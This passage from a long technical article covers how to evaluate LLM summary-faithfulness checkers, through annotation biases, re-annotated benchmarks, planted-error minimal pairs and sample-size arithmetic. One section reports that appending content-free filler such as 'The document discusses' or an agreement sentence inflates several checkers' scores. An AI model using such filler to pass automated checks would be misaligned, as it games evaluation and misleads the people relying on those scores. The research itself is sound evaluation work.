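| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

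The mean did better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other (the part of LLM-AggreFact without CNN and Daily Mail summaries) and on HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the other two benchmarks. A small gap does not prove that annotators were strict, because the mean was only 0.03 ahead in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN where 60% of the labels followed the averaging rule.

The main weakness is that the sentence labels come from models instead of humans. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence, the summary's minimum drops from 1 to 0 but its mean drops only a little, so an inaccurate judge could produce the same pattern even if the annotators were strict. The researchers calculated how often a judge could be wrong before the test failed. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and the other two benchmarks had no limit below 50%. They then labelled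 the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark by hand and found error rates of 10% to 29%, all below the relevant limit.

This answer is only partly convincing. The researchers state that the confidence intervals are also below the limits, but in their own table, all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN extend above 17.5%, and three of the five for AggreFact-Other extend above 32.2%. The calculation also assumes that a judge is equally likely to err in either direction, but the prompt told the judges to reject a sentence when in doubt.

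The two benchmarks with the clearest results have further problems. In the hand-labelled sample from AggreFact-Other, 54% of the "sentences" were fragments or otherwise impossible to judge. The researchers left these out when measuring the judges' error rates, but they do not report doing so for the correlations. A judge that rejected a fragment would lower the minimum to 0 even if the human label was right. The result also depends on the measure, since the minimum did better for four of the five judges with the judges' probabilities and a rank correlation.

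HaluEval treated the reference summaries as faithful and had ChatGPT write unfaithful ones, so its labels do not come from annotators. The mean's lead on HaluEval can show that the reference summaries contain errors, but not how people judge a summary.

The manual review is better evidence. For each benchmark, the researchers checked up to 25 summaries that were labelled faithful but contained a sentence all five judges had rejected.

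| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries with such a sentence | Sentences reviewed | Confirmed unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 |

The reviewers did not see the judges' answers, but they labeled only sentences the judges had rejected, so they could have guessed the answers. Some confirmed errors were leftover web text, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news". Others were the kind that a coarse score hides. For example, one summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the source said the manager was six games from the title.

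A further test used 10,270 summary sentences that people had labelled one by one. The researchers split each sentence into claims, had the same judges label the claims, and again compared the minimum and the mean with the human label. The mean did better in all ten combinations of judge and dataset. Splitting gives a judge about five chances per sentence to raise a false alarm, which could account for part of the lead. When the researchers checked 20 sentences that people had passed but all five judges had faulted, they confirmed nine errors, including these:

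| Fault | Source | Sentence labelled faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | Resolution 21-0386 | Resolution 20-0386 |
| Changed meaning of a number | Tax collection is at 40%, compared with 32% a year earlier | Collection increased by 40% |
| Dropped condition | Concentrations for two named laboratory systems | Concentrations that apply generally |
| Proposal stated as fact | A recommendation to approve terms for a housing site | The city will provide the site |

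People evidently miss detail errors even when they judge one sentence at a time. It is less clear whether they do so because they average or because they don't notice the errors. An annotator who averages would produce labels that match the mean better than the minimum, but so would one who never saw that the resolution number was wrong. The cause matters because reminding annotators to apply the strict rule won't help those who haven't noticed the error.

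### What a second reading of RAGTruth found

RAGTruth's annotators marked individual spans but missed most of the errors that later readers found. Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus* is a re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers and summaries. According to Yu and colleagues, two people reviewed each text independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then revised the labels of RAGTruth's full test set of 2,675 texts to create RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model flagged the 1,546 texts where its judgement differed from the original annotation, and two of the researchers reviewed them. The revised set has 1.68 times as many unfaithful texts and 3.1 times as many unfaithful spans as the original. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of the texts now labelled unfaithful.

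| Type of added span | Share of 3,540 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 39% | The easiest place to enter a country becomes a "common route" to it |
| Numerical or logical error | 25% | 95 passengers and 5 crew become "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 18% | Tentative legal reasoning becomes a settled conclusion |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 8% | "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
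| Other | 10% | – |

Sentence B would be a numerical error, and C could fit either generalisation or inference. More than four-fifths of the added spans are in those three groups, although "unsupported generalisation" seems to include some plain additions as well as lost qualifiers.

Such gaps can reverse a judgement about a checker. In the October 2026 test described earlier, GPT-6 Sol flagged about 499 of the RAGTruth texts labelled clean. If that test used the same 2,675 texts, all of those flags could be among the 676 texts with newly found errors. Perplexity Decider, which had seemed the most precise because it flagged so few of the texts labelled clean, would then have missed many of these errors.

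Niu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.6% of the summaries labeled unfaithful in RAGTruth, but only 31.5% of the summaries it flagged had that label. Some of the other flagged summaries may contain errors that the annotators missed.

### When models propose the errors

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had people review errors that models reported, much as in FINAL. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 1,600 summaries from SummEval and 235 from QAGS. For each summary, each model had to quote an unsupported span and give a reason, or answer "none". Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the dataset label did not all agree, including all 41 from QAGS and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval.

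When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS and 55 of 63 from SummEval. They sided with the models much more often when the models reported an error in a summary labelled faithful (43 of 44 cases) than when the models passed a summary labelled unfaithful (27 of 40).

Atasoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the original labels are unreliable. That is plausible, given what happened with RAGTruth, but the reviewers saw the models' quotes and reasons before deciding. Specific complaints are persuasive, and without a blind group, there is no way to tell how much they swayed the reviewers. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the final label was set by a majority vote that included both models, so the models' votes helped determine whether their own judgments were counted as correct.

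Even with perfectly impartial reviewers, this method favours the errors that models detect. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 errors. The original annotators found 40, and a model detects 60% of the errors they found and 60% of those they missed.

| | Original labels | After people check the model's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the labels | 40 | 76 |
| Of these, found by the model | 24 | 60 |
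| Model's measured recall | 60% | 79% |
| Correct flags counted as false alarms | 36 | 0 |

The original labels give the right recall but understate the model's precision. The revised labels correct the precision but overstate the recall, because they still omit the 24 errors that neither the annotators nor the model found. A checker from another model family that also found 60% of all errors would have a recall of about 60% on the revised labels and look much worse than the model used to revise them.

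RAGTruth's two re-annotations show this kind of pattern. With GPT-4o mini, RT4CHART had a recall of 0.718 on the 408 texts that two people had reviewed independently. On RAGTruth-Enhance, where a model chose which texts to review, its recall was 0.892 for answers and 0.829 for summaries. The texts differ, so the labelling method may not be the only cause of the difference in recall. Yu and colleagues also checked 70 texts on which the model and the original annotators had agreed, and found more than 98% of the labels correct. That is reassuring, but one mistake in 70 texts is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 8%.

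Model suggestions are still worth using, because without them hundreds of real errors would go unlabelled. The model that suggests errors should not be one of the checkers under test, or closely related to one. Annotators should also label a random sample of texts without seeing any suggestions, so that evaluators can compare each checker's recall on labels made with and without them.

### Audits of products in use

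Benchmarks mostly consist of short news articles, but audits of real products show how annotators handle longer sources and vaguer claims. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) examines "hotel highlights", one-sentence selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. One example wrongly says that a hotel in Dubai has views across the Hudson River.

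After three pilot studies, the researchers hired 124 native English speakers through a crowdsourcing site to mark errors in 496 highlights. Two people marked each highlight. Each person marked eight highlights and two attention checks with obvious errors, and could earn a bonus for passing both checks. The whole exercise cost nearly £800.

Only 24% of the annotators passed. They marked errors in 42% of the highlights, but experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32. Of the rest, 13 would probably not lead to a complaint, 13 might lead to one, and two could lead to a demand for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation.

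Unlike RAGTruth's annotators, who marked too little, these annotators marked too much. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that people marked a detail as unsupported when they could not find it quickly in the description, since the problem was worse with longer descriptions. The instructions had encouraged them to use the search function. Pairs of annotators also rarely marked the same words. Even with the more lenient of two scoring methods, the F1 between them was 0.34 for long descriptions and 0.28 for short ones.

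Careful annotators may also struggle with long sources. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compare a subtle error in such material to a needle in a haystack. Their dataset has sources of up to 94,000 characters, labels for each sentence, and up to six annotations per item.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, used journalists instead of crowd workers to rate about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants common questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", in 14 languages. According to DW, the German international broadcaster, the study used the same method as a BBC study from February 2025.

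EBU (2025) reports in a press release that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31% of the answers and accuracy in 20%. When minor problems are included, 81% had at least one issue, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The 45% includes wrong or missing attributions as well as wrong facts. An assistant answering a news question also has no single source to be faithful to, so the figure is not a rate of unfaithful summaries. Gemini accounts for much of it, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three would average about 35%.

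The BBC/EBU study's categories are more useful for evaluating summaries than its headline figure. The full report discusses the accuracy of direct quotes, the separation of opinion from fact, and over-confidence, and its companion toolkit lists an over-confident tone as a separate problem. A journalist who has to consider certainty separately is more likely to notice a missing "may" than one who only has to decide whether an answer is accurate.

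### A protocol for numbers and qualifiers

An annotator who reads sentence B and asks "Is this right?" may see a drug, a weight loss and a plausible figure, and accept it. The error is much harder to miss if the form requires the annotator to enter the matching figure from the source. The form below does this for the drug trial summary.

| Sentence | What to check | Words copied from the source | Answer |
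|---|---|---|---|
| A | 412 adults | S1: "412 adults with type 2 diabetes" | Same |
| B | 8.4 kg | S2: "4.8 kg with the drug" | Different |
| C | Whom does the claim cover? | S3: "Among patients under 65" | Limit missing |
| C | How certain is it? | S3: "may also reduce", "not statistically significant" | Both missing |
| D | 31% | S4: "31% of treated patients" | Same |
| E | Who funded the study? | S5: "The manufacturer paid for the study" | Same |

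The full procedure could work as follows.

1. Before anyone starts, the evaluator writes down how to treat true additions, rounding and sentences that are misleading but not strictly unsupported.
2. A program lists every number, date and unit in the summary. The form also asks of every sentence whom it covers, under what conditions, and how certain it is. Because it asks about correct and incorrect details alike, it doesn't suggest where the errors are.
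3. For each item, the annotator copies the relevant words from the source and chooses "same", "different", "limit missing" or "not found". A program confirms that the copied words occur in the source.
4. A second person searches the source again for every "not found". This guards against the false alarms in the hotel audit.
5. The annotator labels each sentence but never rates the whole summary. A program applies the strict rule or any other rule afterwards.
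6. Two people complete the form independently. Only then do they see a model's suggestions, some of which the evaluator has deliberately made wrong. The dataset keeps their answers from before and after.
7. A third person settles the remaining disagreements, and the dataset keeps the original answers so that a majority vote cannot erase an error that only one person noticed.

Attention checks should resemble the errors that matter. An annotator who notices that a summary places the Hudson River in Dubai may still miss two swapped digits, so some checks should contain a changed figure or a deleted "may".

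Keeping the two annotators' answers separate also lets evaluators estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one annotator finds 20 real errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so both missed about five. The method assumes that the annotators miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same subtle errors, as is likely with hedges, the true number is higher.

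## Testing a checker with planted errors

People often miss a wrong number or a dropped "may" in a summary, so their labels are a weak basis for measuring how well a checker finds such errors. Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the evaluator already knows where each error is. The evaluator takes a faithful summary, changes one detail and runs the checker on the result.

A good checker must catch planted errors and also give the same verdict after a harmless rewording. Catching the errors isn't enough, since a checker that rejected every text would catch them all.

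| Version | Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful original | Those on the drug lost 4.8 kg on average. | Pass |
| Planted error | Those on the drug lost 8.4 kg on average. | Fail |
| Harmless rewording | On average, treated patients weighed 4.8 kg less. | Pass |

The error swaps two digits, while the rewording changes most of the sentence. A checker that mainly measured similarity of wording would wrongly accept the error and reject the rewording.

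### Minimal pairs

*BUMP* (2022) introduced 889 minimal pairs. Each pair consists of a reference summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article and a copy to which a crowd worker added one error with as small an edit as possible. Workers had to add a specified type of error for 693 pairs and could choose the type for the other 196.

The benchmark measures the share of pairs in which the faulty copy gets the lower score, and the AUC, which shows how well a single cut-off could separate faithful summaries from faulty ones across all the articles. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a checker gives the faithful and faulty versions 0.80 and 0.78 in one pair, and 0.40 and 0.38 in another. The faulty copy scores lower in both pairs, so the first measure is 100%. But no single cut-off classifies more than three of the four summaries correctly, and the AUC is 75%.

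The table shows this for three checkers on the 693 pairs. BARTScore rates a summary by the probability a language model assigns to it, given the source. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of pairs in which the faulty copy scored lower, and the second is the AUC. Guessing would give about 50 on both.

| Planted error | BARTScore | QAFactEval | SummaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate, misstatement | 96.6 / 60.7 | 79.3 / 66.7 | 61.2 / 53.4 |
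| Predicate, addition | 94.7 / 58.1 | 86.8 / 73.5 | 67.1 / 57.4 |
| Entity, misstatement | 93.0 / 63.9 | 91.4 / 77.7 | 75.8 / 58.0 |
| Entity, addition | 97.4 / 63.5 | 90.4 / 78.4 | 79.1 / 57.5 |
| Circumstance, misstatement | 85.4 / 55.4 | 81.7 / 71.3 | 74.4 / 57.2 |
| Circumstance, addition | 85.9 / 57.0 | 85.9 / 73.9 | 73.1 / 59.3 |
| Coreference | 86.7 / 59.7 | 70.4 / 58.2 | 46.9 / 50.1 |
| All | 91.9 / 60.1 | 84.0 / 71.5 | 68.4 / 55.9 |

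BARTScore nearly always gave the faulty copy a lower score than the original, but its scores vary so much between articles that a single cut-off would work badly. It could help an editor choose between two drafts of the same summary. An editor with only one draft needs a measure with a high AUC, and QAFactEval had the highest of the twelve tested. SummaC did no better than guessing at detecting wrong pronouns and references, probably because it compares sentences one at a time.

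Some reference summaries may have contained errors before the workers edited them. This hardly affects the comparison within a pair, because the edited copy still has one more error than the original, but it lowers the AUC, because the benchmark counts every reference summary as faithful.

These results date from 2022 and provide little evidence about detail errors. *BUMP* counts changed quantities as entity errors and has no type for a dropped hedge. One of the free edits is similar to a dropped hedge, changing a footballer who "has signed" a contract to one who "is considering signing" it. Scores fell on eight of the twelve measures after this edit, and on all twelve when another worker changed "urged" to "discouraged" in the same summary.

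### Corrections, harmless edits and filler

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) examines both requirements with six checkers: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval (which answers yes-or-no questions about a summary) and a judge based on GPT-4o mini. The study used summaries that annotators had marked as faulty and then corrected with small edits. A good checker should score the corrected version higher. GPT-4 also rewrote the faulty summaries with edits meant to preserve the facts, such as paraphrasing or simplifying, which should barely change the score.

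QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully rise after corrections. With every checker except QuestEval and the GPT-4o mini judge, adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary often raised the score at least as much as correcting the error. When a checker averages over sentences, adding a sentence that scores above the average raises the summary's score. The drug trial summary had a mean entailment score of 0.848, and a copied source sentence scoring 0.99 would raise it to 0.872 with both errors still in place.

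Adding text with no factual content can also raise a checker's score. Ramprasad and Wallace found that the word pair "document discusses" was typical of high-scoring summaries, so they added "The document discusses" to other summaries. In a separate test, they added a sentence stating that the summary agreed with the document. These additions raised scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, often more than the gain from using a better summariser. In one example, chosen because it was striking, adding a sentence about agreement raised AlignScore's score for an unsupported claim about the release of the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.5.

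The researchers trained a small neural network to predict human labels from features such as word overlap, to see how far surface cues could explain the scores. They called a summary easy if the network was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six checkers did worse on the hard summaries, and the drop was sharp for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. This suggests that the checkers rely partly on the same cues. But summaries with wrong human labels would also tend to end up in the hard group, and a checker that judged them correctly would lose points.

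The GPT-4o mini judge was the most stable of the six, though its own knowledge sometimes interfered with its scoring. When the source contained a false statement, the judge scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. It made the equivalent mistake in 0.2% of cases when the source was true.

### Rewording summaries of long documents

A year later, *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) applied seven harmless edits to 260 summaries of science fiction stories, 351 summaries of legal judgments and 100 answers based on computer science papers. GPT-4o paraphrased each text, simplified its sentences, replaced words with synonyms, reduced its vocabulary, shortened it, inserted an unrelated sentence from the source, or added negations meant to keep the meaning, such as "not inexpensive" for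 "expensive".

The study planted no errors, so it measures false alarms but not missed errors. A checker that gave every text 0.9 would get a perfect result. The table shows mean scores for the legal summaries with four of the seven edits.

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
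| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC zero-shot | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

AlignScore's drop from 0.52 to 0.38 after paraphrasing is a practical problem, because a summary with the average score would go from passing to failing at a cut-off of 0.5. MiniCheck looks steady apart from negation, but averages can hide instability, since a rise of 0.2 for one summary cancels a fall of 0.2 for another. When Mujahid and colleagues ignored the direction of the changes, the legal summaries had the largest changes overall and the computer science answers the smallest. Stability also means little when a score is already close to its minimum. BARTScore's mean for the original story summaries was 0.03, so it could hardly go lower.

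The negation edits produced the most dramatic result, but they probably did not preserve the meaning. The researchers used an entailment model to compare the edited sentences with the original summaries. It labelled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. They argue that contradictions are to be expected, because they ran the model on single sentences while GPT-4o could spread a negation over the whole summary. That is hard to accept given their own example, in which the original states that certain neural networks "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" and the edited version states that they do not, a change that should lower a checker's score.

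Ramprasad and Wallace give a better example of trouble with negation. They reworded a sentence saying that someone "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day to say that the person did not realise it was not on that day. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores after rewordings of this kind.

### Similar words, different facts

Text embeddings can fail in a related way. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, which programs use to measure how similar two texts are. In *Focus On Facts* (November 2026), Adeola tested a small embedding model on 8,327 passages. Each came with a rewrite that kept the facts and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. The model rated the near-copy as closer to the original than the rewrite was in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which must have contributed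 to this result.

After training on similar examples, the model ranked the faithful rewrite first in 29.4% of cases, a large improvement but still a minority. It also made a new kind of mistake. It gave one faulty summary of an article about Liverpool football club a similarity of 0.89 to the article, up from 0.41 before retraining. The summary had the right names, including Steven Gerrard and Raheem Sterling, but made false claims about Sterling and drug use. Apparently the shared names outweighed the wrong relation between them. This is a single case, and in another the retrained model penalised a wrong relation more than the original did. Still, an evaluator should not use embedding similarity to decide whether a rewording is harmless, since it could reject a good paraphrase and accept a changed fact.

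### Building a test for one's own summaries

None of these collections measures recall separately for dropped hedges, subgroups and conditions, and tests with typed errors in numbers cover only part of what an evaluator needs. The procedure below covers six kinds of detail error.

1. Collect faithful summaries from the field where the checker will be used. Two people should check each one against its source, because, as *Averaging Bias* found, a label of "faithful" can hide errors.
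2. Plant one error in a copy of each summary, and record its kind and location.
3. Reword the same sentence in another copy without changing its meaning.
4. Have people confirm that the source contradicts or fails to support the planted error, and that it supports the rewording.
5. Run the checker on all three versions separately and in random order, with the cut-off and prompt it will have in use.
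6. Report recall and false alarms for each kind of error.

The drug trial provides examples of five kinds of planted error. The example in the last row needs a source stating that the drug is safe when taken with food.

| Kind | Faithful sentence | Planted error | Harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Those on the drug lost 4.8 kg on average. | Those on the drug lost 8.4 kg on average. | Treated patients lost an average of 4.8 kg. |
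| Unit | Those on the drug lost 4.8 kg on average. | Those on the drug lost 4.8 pounds on average. | Those on the drug lost 10.6 pounds on average. |
| Date or duration | After 12 months, those on the drug had lost weight. | After 18 months, those on the drug had lost weight. | A year later, those on the drug had lost weight. |
| Hedge | Among patients under 65 the drug may reduce hospital admissions. | Among patients under 65 the drug reduces hospital admissions. | Among patients under 65 the drug might lower hospital admissions. |
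| Subgroup | Among patients under 65 the drug may reduce hospital admissions. | The drug may reduce hospital admissions. | The drug may reduce hospital admissions in people younger than 65. |
| Condition | The drug is safe when taken with food. | The drug is safe. | Taken with food, the drug is safe. |

The subgroup error depends on reading "the drug" as a claim about patients in general, so the evaluator should settle that rule in advance.

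Step 4 matters because a random change does not always produce an error. In an early test of this kind, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings*, hid a word in a summary and replaced it with a language model's best guess other than the original word. They made three such changes in each of 2,000 human-written summaries. The scores they tested correlated at only 0.04 to 0.17 with the presence of these changes. The scores were probably insensitive, but the method did not remove harmless substitutes, such as synonyms, which may explain part of the weak result.

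A language model can write the pairs, but it should not make the final decision about which ones to keep. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. When three models chose the better sentence in each English pair, they caught 9% to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer most people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. The models also flagged valid pairs. In English and Quebec French, other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the valid pairs that the main filter flagged than on the valid pairs it accepted. Removing everything it flagged raised those models' scores by 5.6 points more than removing pairs at random. Grammar is a different task, but a faithfulness test could also become too easy if a model discarded the pairs that are difficult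 for it and similar judges.

The errors should also vary in difficulty. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) measures whether language models detect altered legal citations, which it grades as easy, medium or hard. Recall was high on easy citations, but on hard ones it ranged from 36.5% to 60.6% in court opinions and from 51.5% to 82.7% in legal briefs. No model combined high recall on hard citations with a low false alarm rate. In the weight-loss example, 48 kg would be an easy error, 8.4 kg a medium one and 4.6 kg a hard one.

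The position of the evidence in the source should vary too. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a small entailment model missed single altered facts in summaries because the part of the source it received ended before the relevant passage. If all the planted errors concern the opening paragraphs, the test will not reveal this problem.

The faithful originals also help show whether a checker is reacting to the planted error or to something else in the summary. If it flags 80 of 100 faulty copies but also flags the original in 15 of those 80 cases, only 65 summaries went from unflagged to flagged when the error was added.

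### How many pairs to use

The usual 95% interval for a recall of *p* measured on *n* pairs is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a recall of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 8 percentage points with 100 pairs and 4 with 400. These margins apply to each kind of error separately, so testing all six kinds with 100 pairs each takes 600 pairs. The pairs are best spread over many sources, because errors in the same summary may all be easy or all be hard to detect for the same reason.

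Small tests can be almost uninformative. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) includes a test of whether language models notice faults planted in database queries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly accepted 10 of the 15 queries that had no fault. The 95% interval for that rate, 42% to 85%, is wide enough to include both a nearly useless checker and a fairly good one.

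The simple formula is unreliable when the result is close to 0% or 100%. If a checker flags none of 100 harmless rewordings, the formula gives an interval of zero width, but the true false alarm rate could still be about 3%. An evaluator who plans to reject a summary for a single flag therefore needs far more than 100 rewordings.

Comparing two checkers takes fewer pairs if both run on the same ones. Suppose checker X catches 80 of 100 errors and checker Y catches 70. The confidence intervals for their catch rates overlap. But if X caught 15 errors that Y missed and Y caught 5 that X missed, equally good checkers would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

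### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

One objection to planted errors is that they differ from the errors summarisers make. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared errors planted by FactCC's rules with those in real summaries. On BBC articles, 60% of the errors made by BART, a summariser of the time, involved added information, whereas the rules mostly swap names, numbers and pronouns. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences. For example, one article reported that two boys were in hospital after a trip to the US Virgin Islands, but the summary said they were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands". Checkers trained on planted errors did poorly on the real ones.

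Planted errors can be harder to detect than the errors models make. On *BUMP*, most AUC values were between 50% and 70%, compared with 70% to 84% on a set of model-written summaries from the same news sources. The ranking of the checkers also changed. QuestEval was among the better checkers on the planted errors and the worst on the model-written summaries. A planted-error test can therefore make a checker look better or worse than it is, and can reverse a comparison between checkers.

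*FACTWASH* (2026), which studies AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, provides the most worrying evidence on hedges. A language-model judge did well on deliberately tricky test phrases, with nearly twice the recall of the paper's own filter. But on real output from a system that extracts facts for an AI agent's memory, the judge missed 14 of the 20 cases that a person had flagged. It often wrote that the "core fact" had survived. It caught conspicuous markers such as "rumor has it" but passed rewrites that sounded plausible. A larger model narrowed the gap but did not close it. Twenty cases is a small sample, but a test with only conspicuous hedges would clearly have made the judge look better than it was.

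Planted errors can be useful for training a checker. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors only on errors planted in peer reviews of scientific papers. One detector found all 20 real errors that annotators had identified in 1,161 authentic reviews, but its false alarm rate was 22.1%, so a user would have had to look through roughly 250 false alarms. This is not evidence about testing a checker, but it does suggest that planted and real errors have something in common.

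In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models damage reference texts to six degrees, from a harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and ranked automatic scores by how well they tracked the damage. They then compared this ranking with one based on human judgements. For question answering, the correlation between the rankings exceeded 0.9 in several settings. For summarisation, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on the model that did the damage and its prompt. The human judgements for summaries measured how much of the expected content was present, not faithfulness, so the low values are weak evidence against testing with planted errors.

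The best reply to the objection is to draw narrower conclusions from the test. A planted-error test can show that a checker misses a swapped figure in a plain sentence, and such a checker is unlikely to catch the same error reliably in a more complicated one. But high recall on planted errors does not guarantee high recall on natural ones. The test also cannot estimate how often a summariser makes errors, because the evaluator chose how many to plant.

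Evaluators can also make the errors more natural. *Mycelium* distinguishes errors that researchers write from "semi-natural" ones, which models make under conditions that encourage mistakes. Selvam and Ghosh altered facts in the source before the summariser read it, which also leaves the wording of the error to the model. To test hedges, the evaluator could delete "may" from S3 and check the resulting summary against the original source.

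Natural errors can also form minimal pairs. When a reviewer finds an error in the summariser's real output, correcting only that error gives a faithful version to pair with the faulty one, as in the pairs that Ramprasad and Wallace used. Even 50 such pairs make a useful comparison. If a checker catches 80% of the planted hedge errors but only 40% of the natural ones, the evaluator should rely on the 40% figure and plant subtler errors in the next test.
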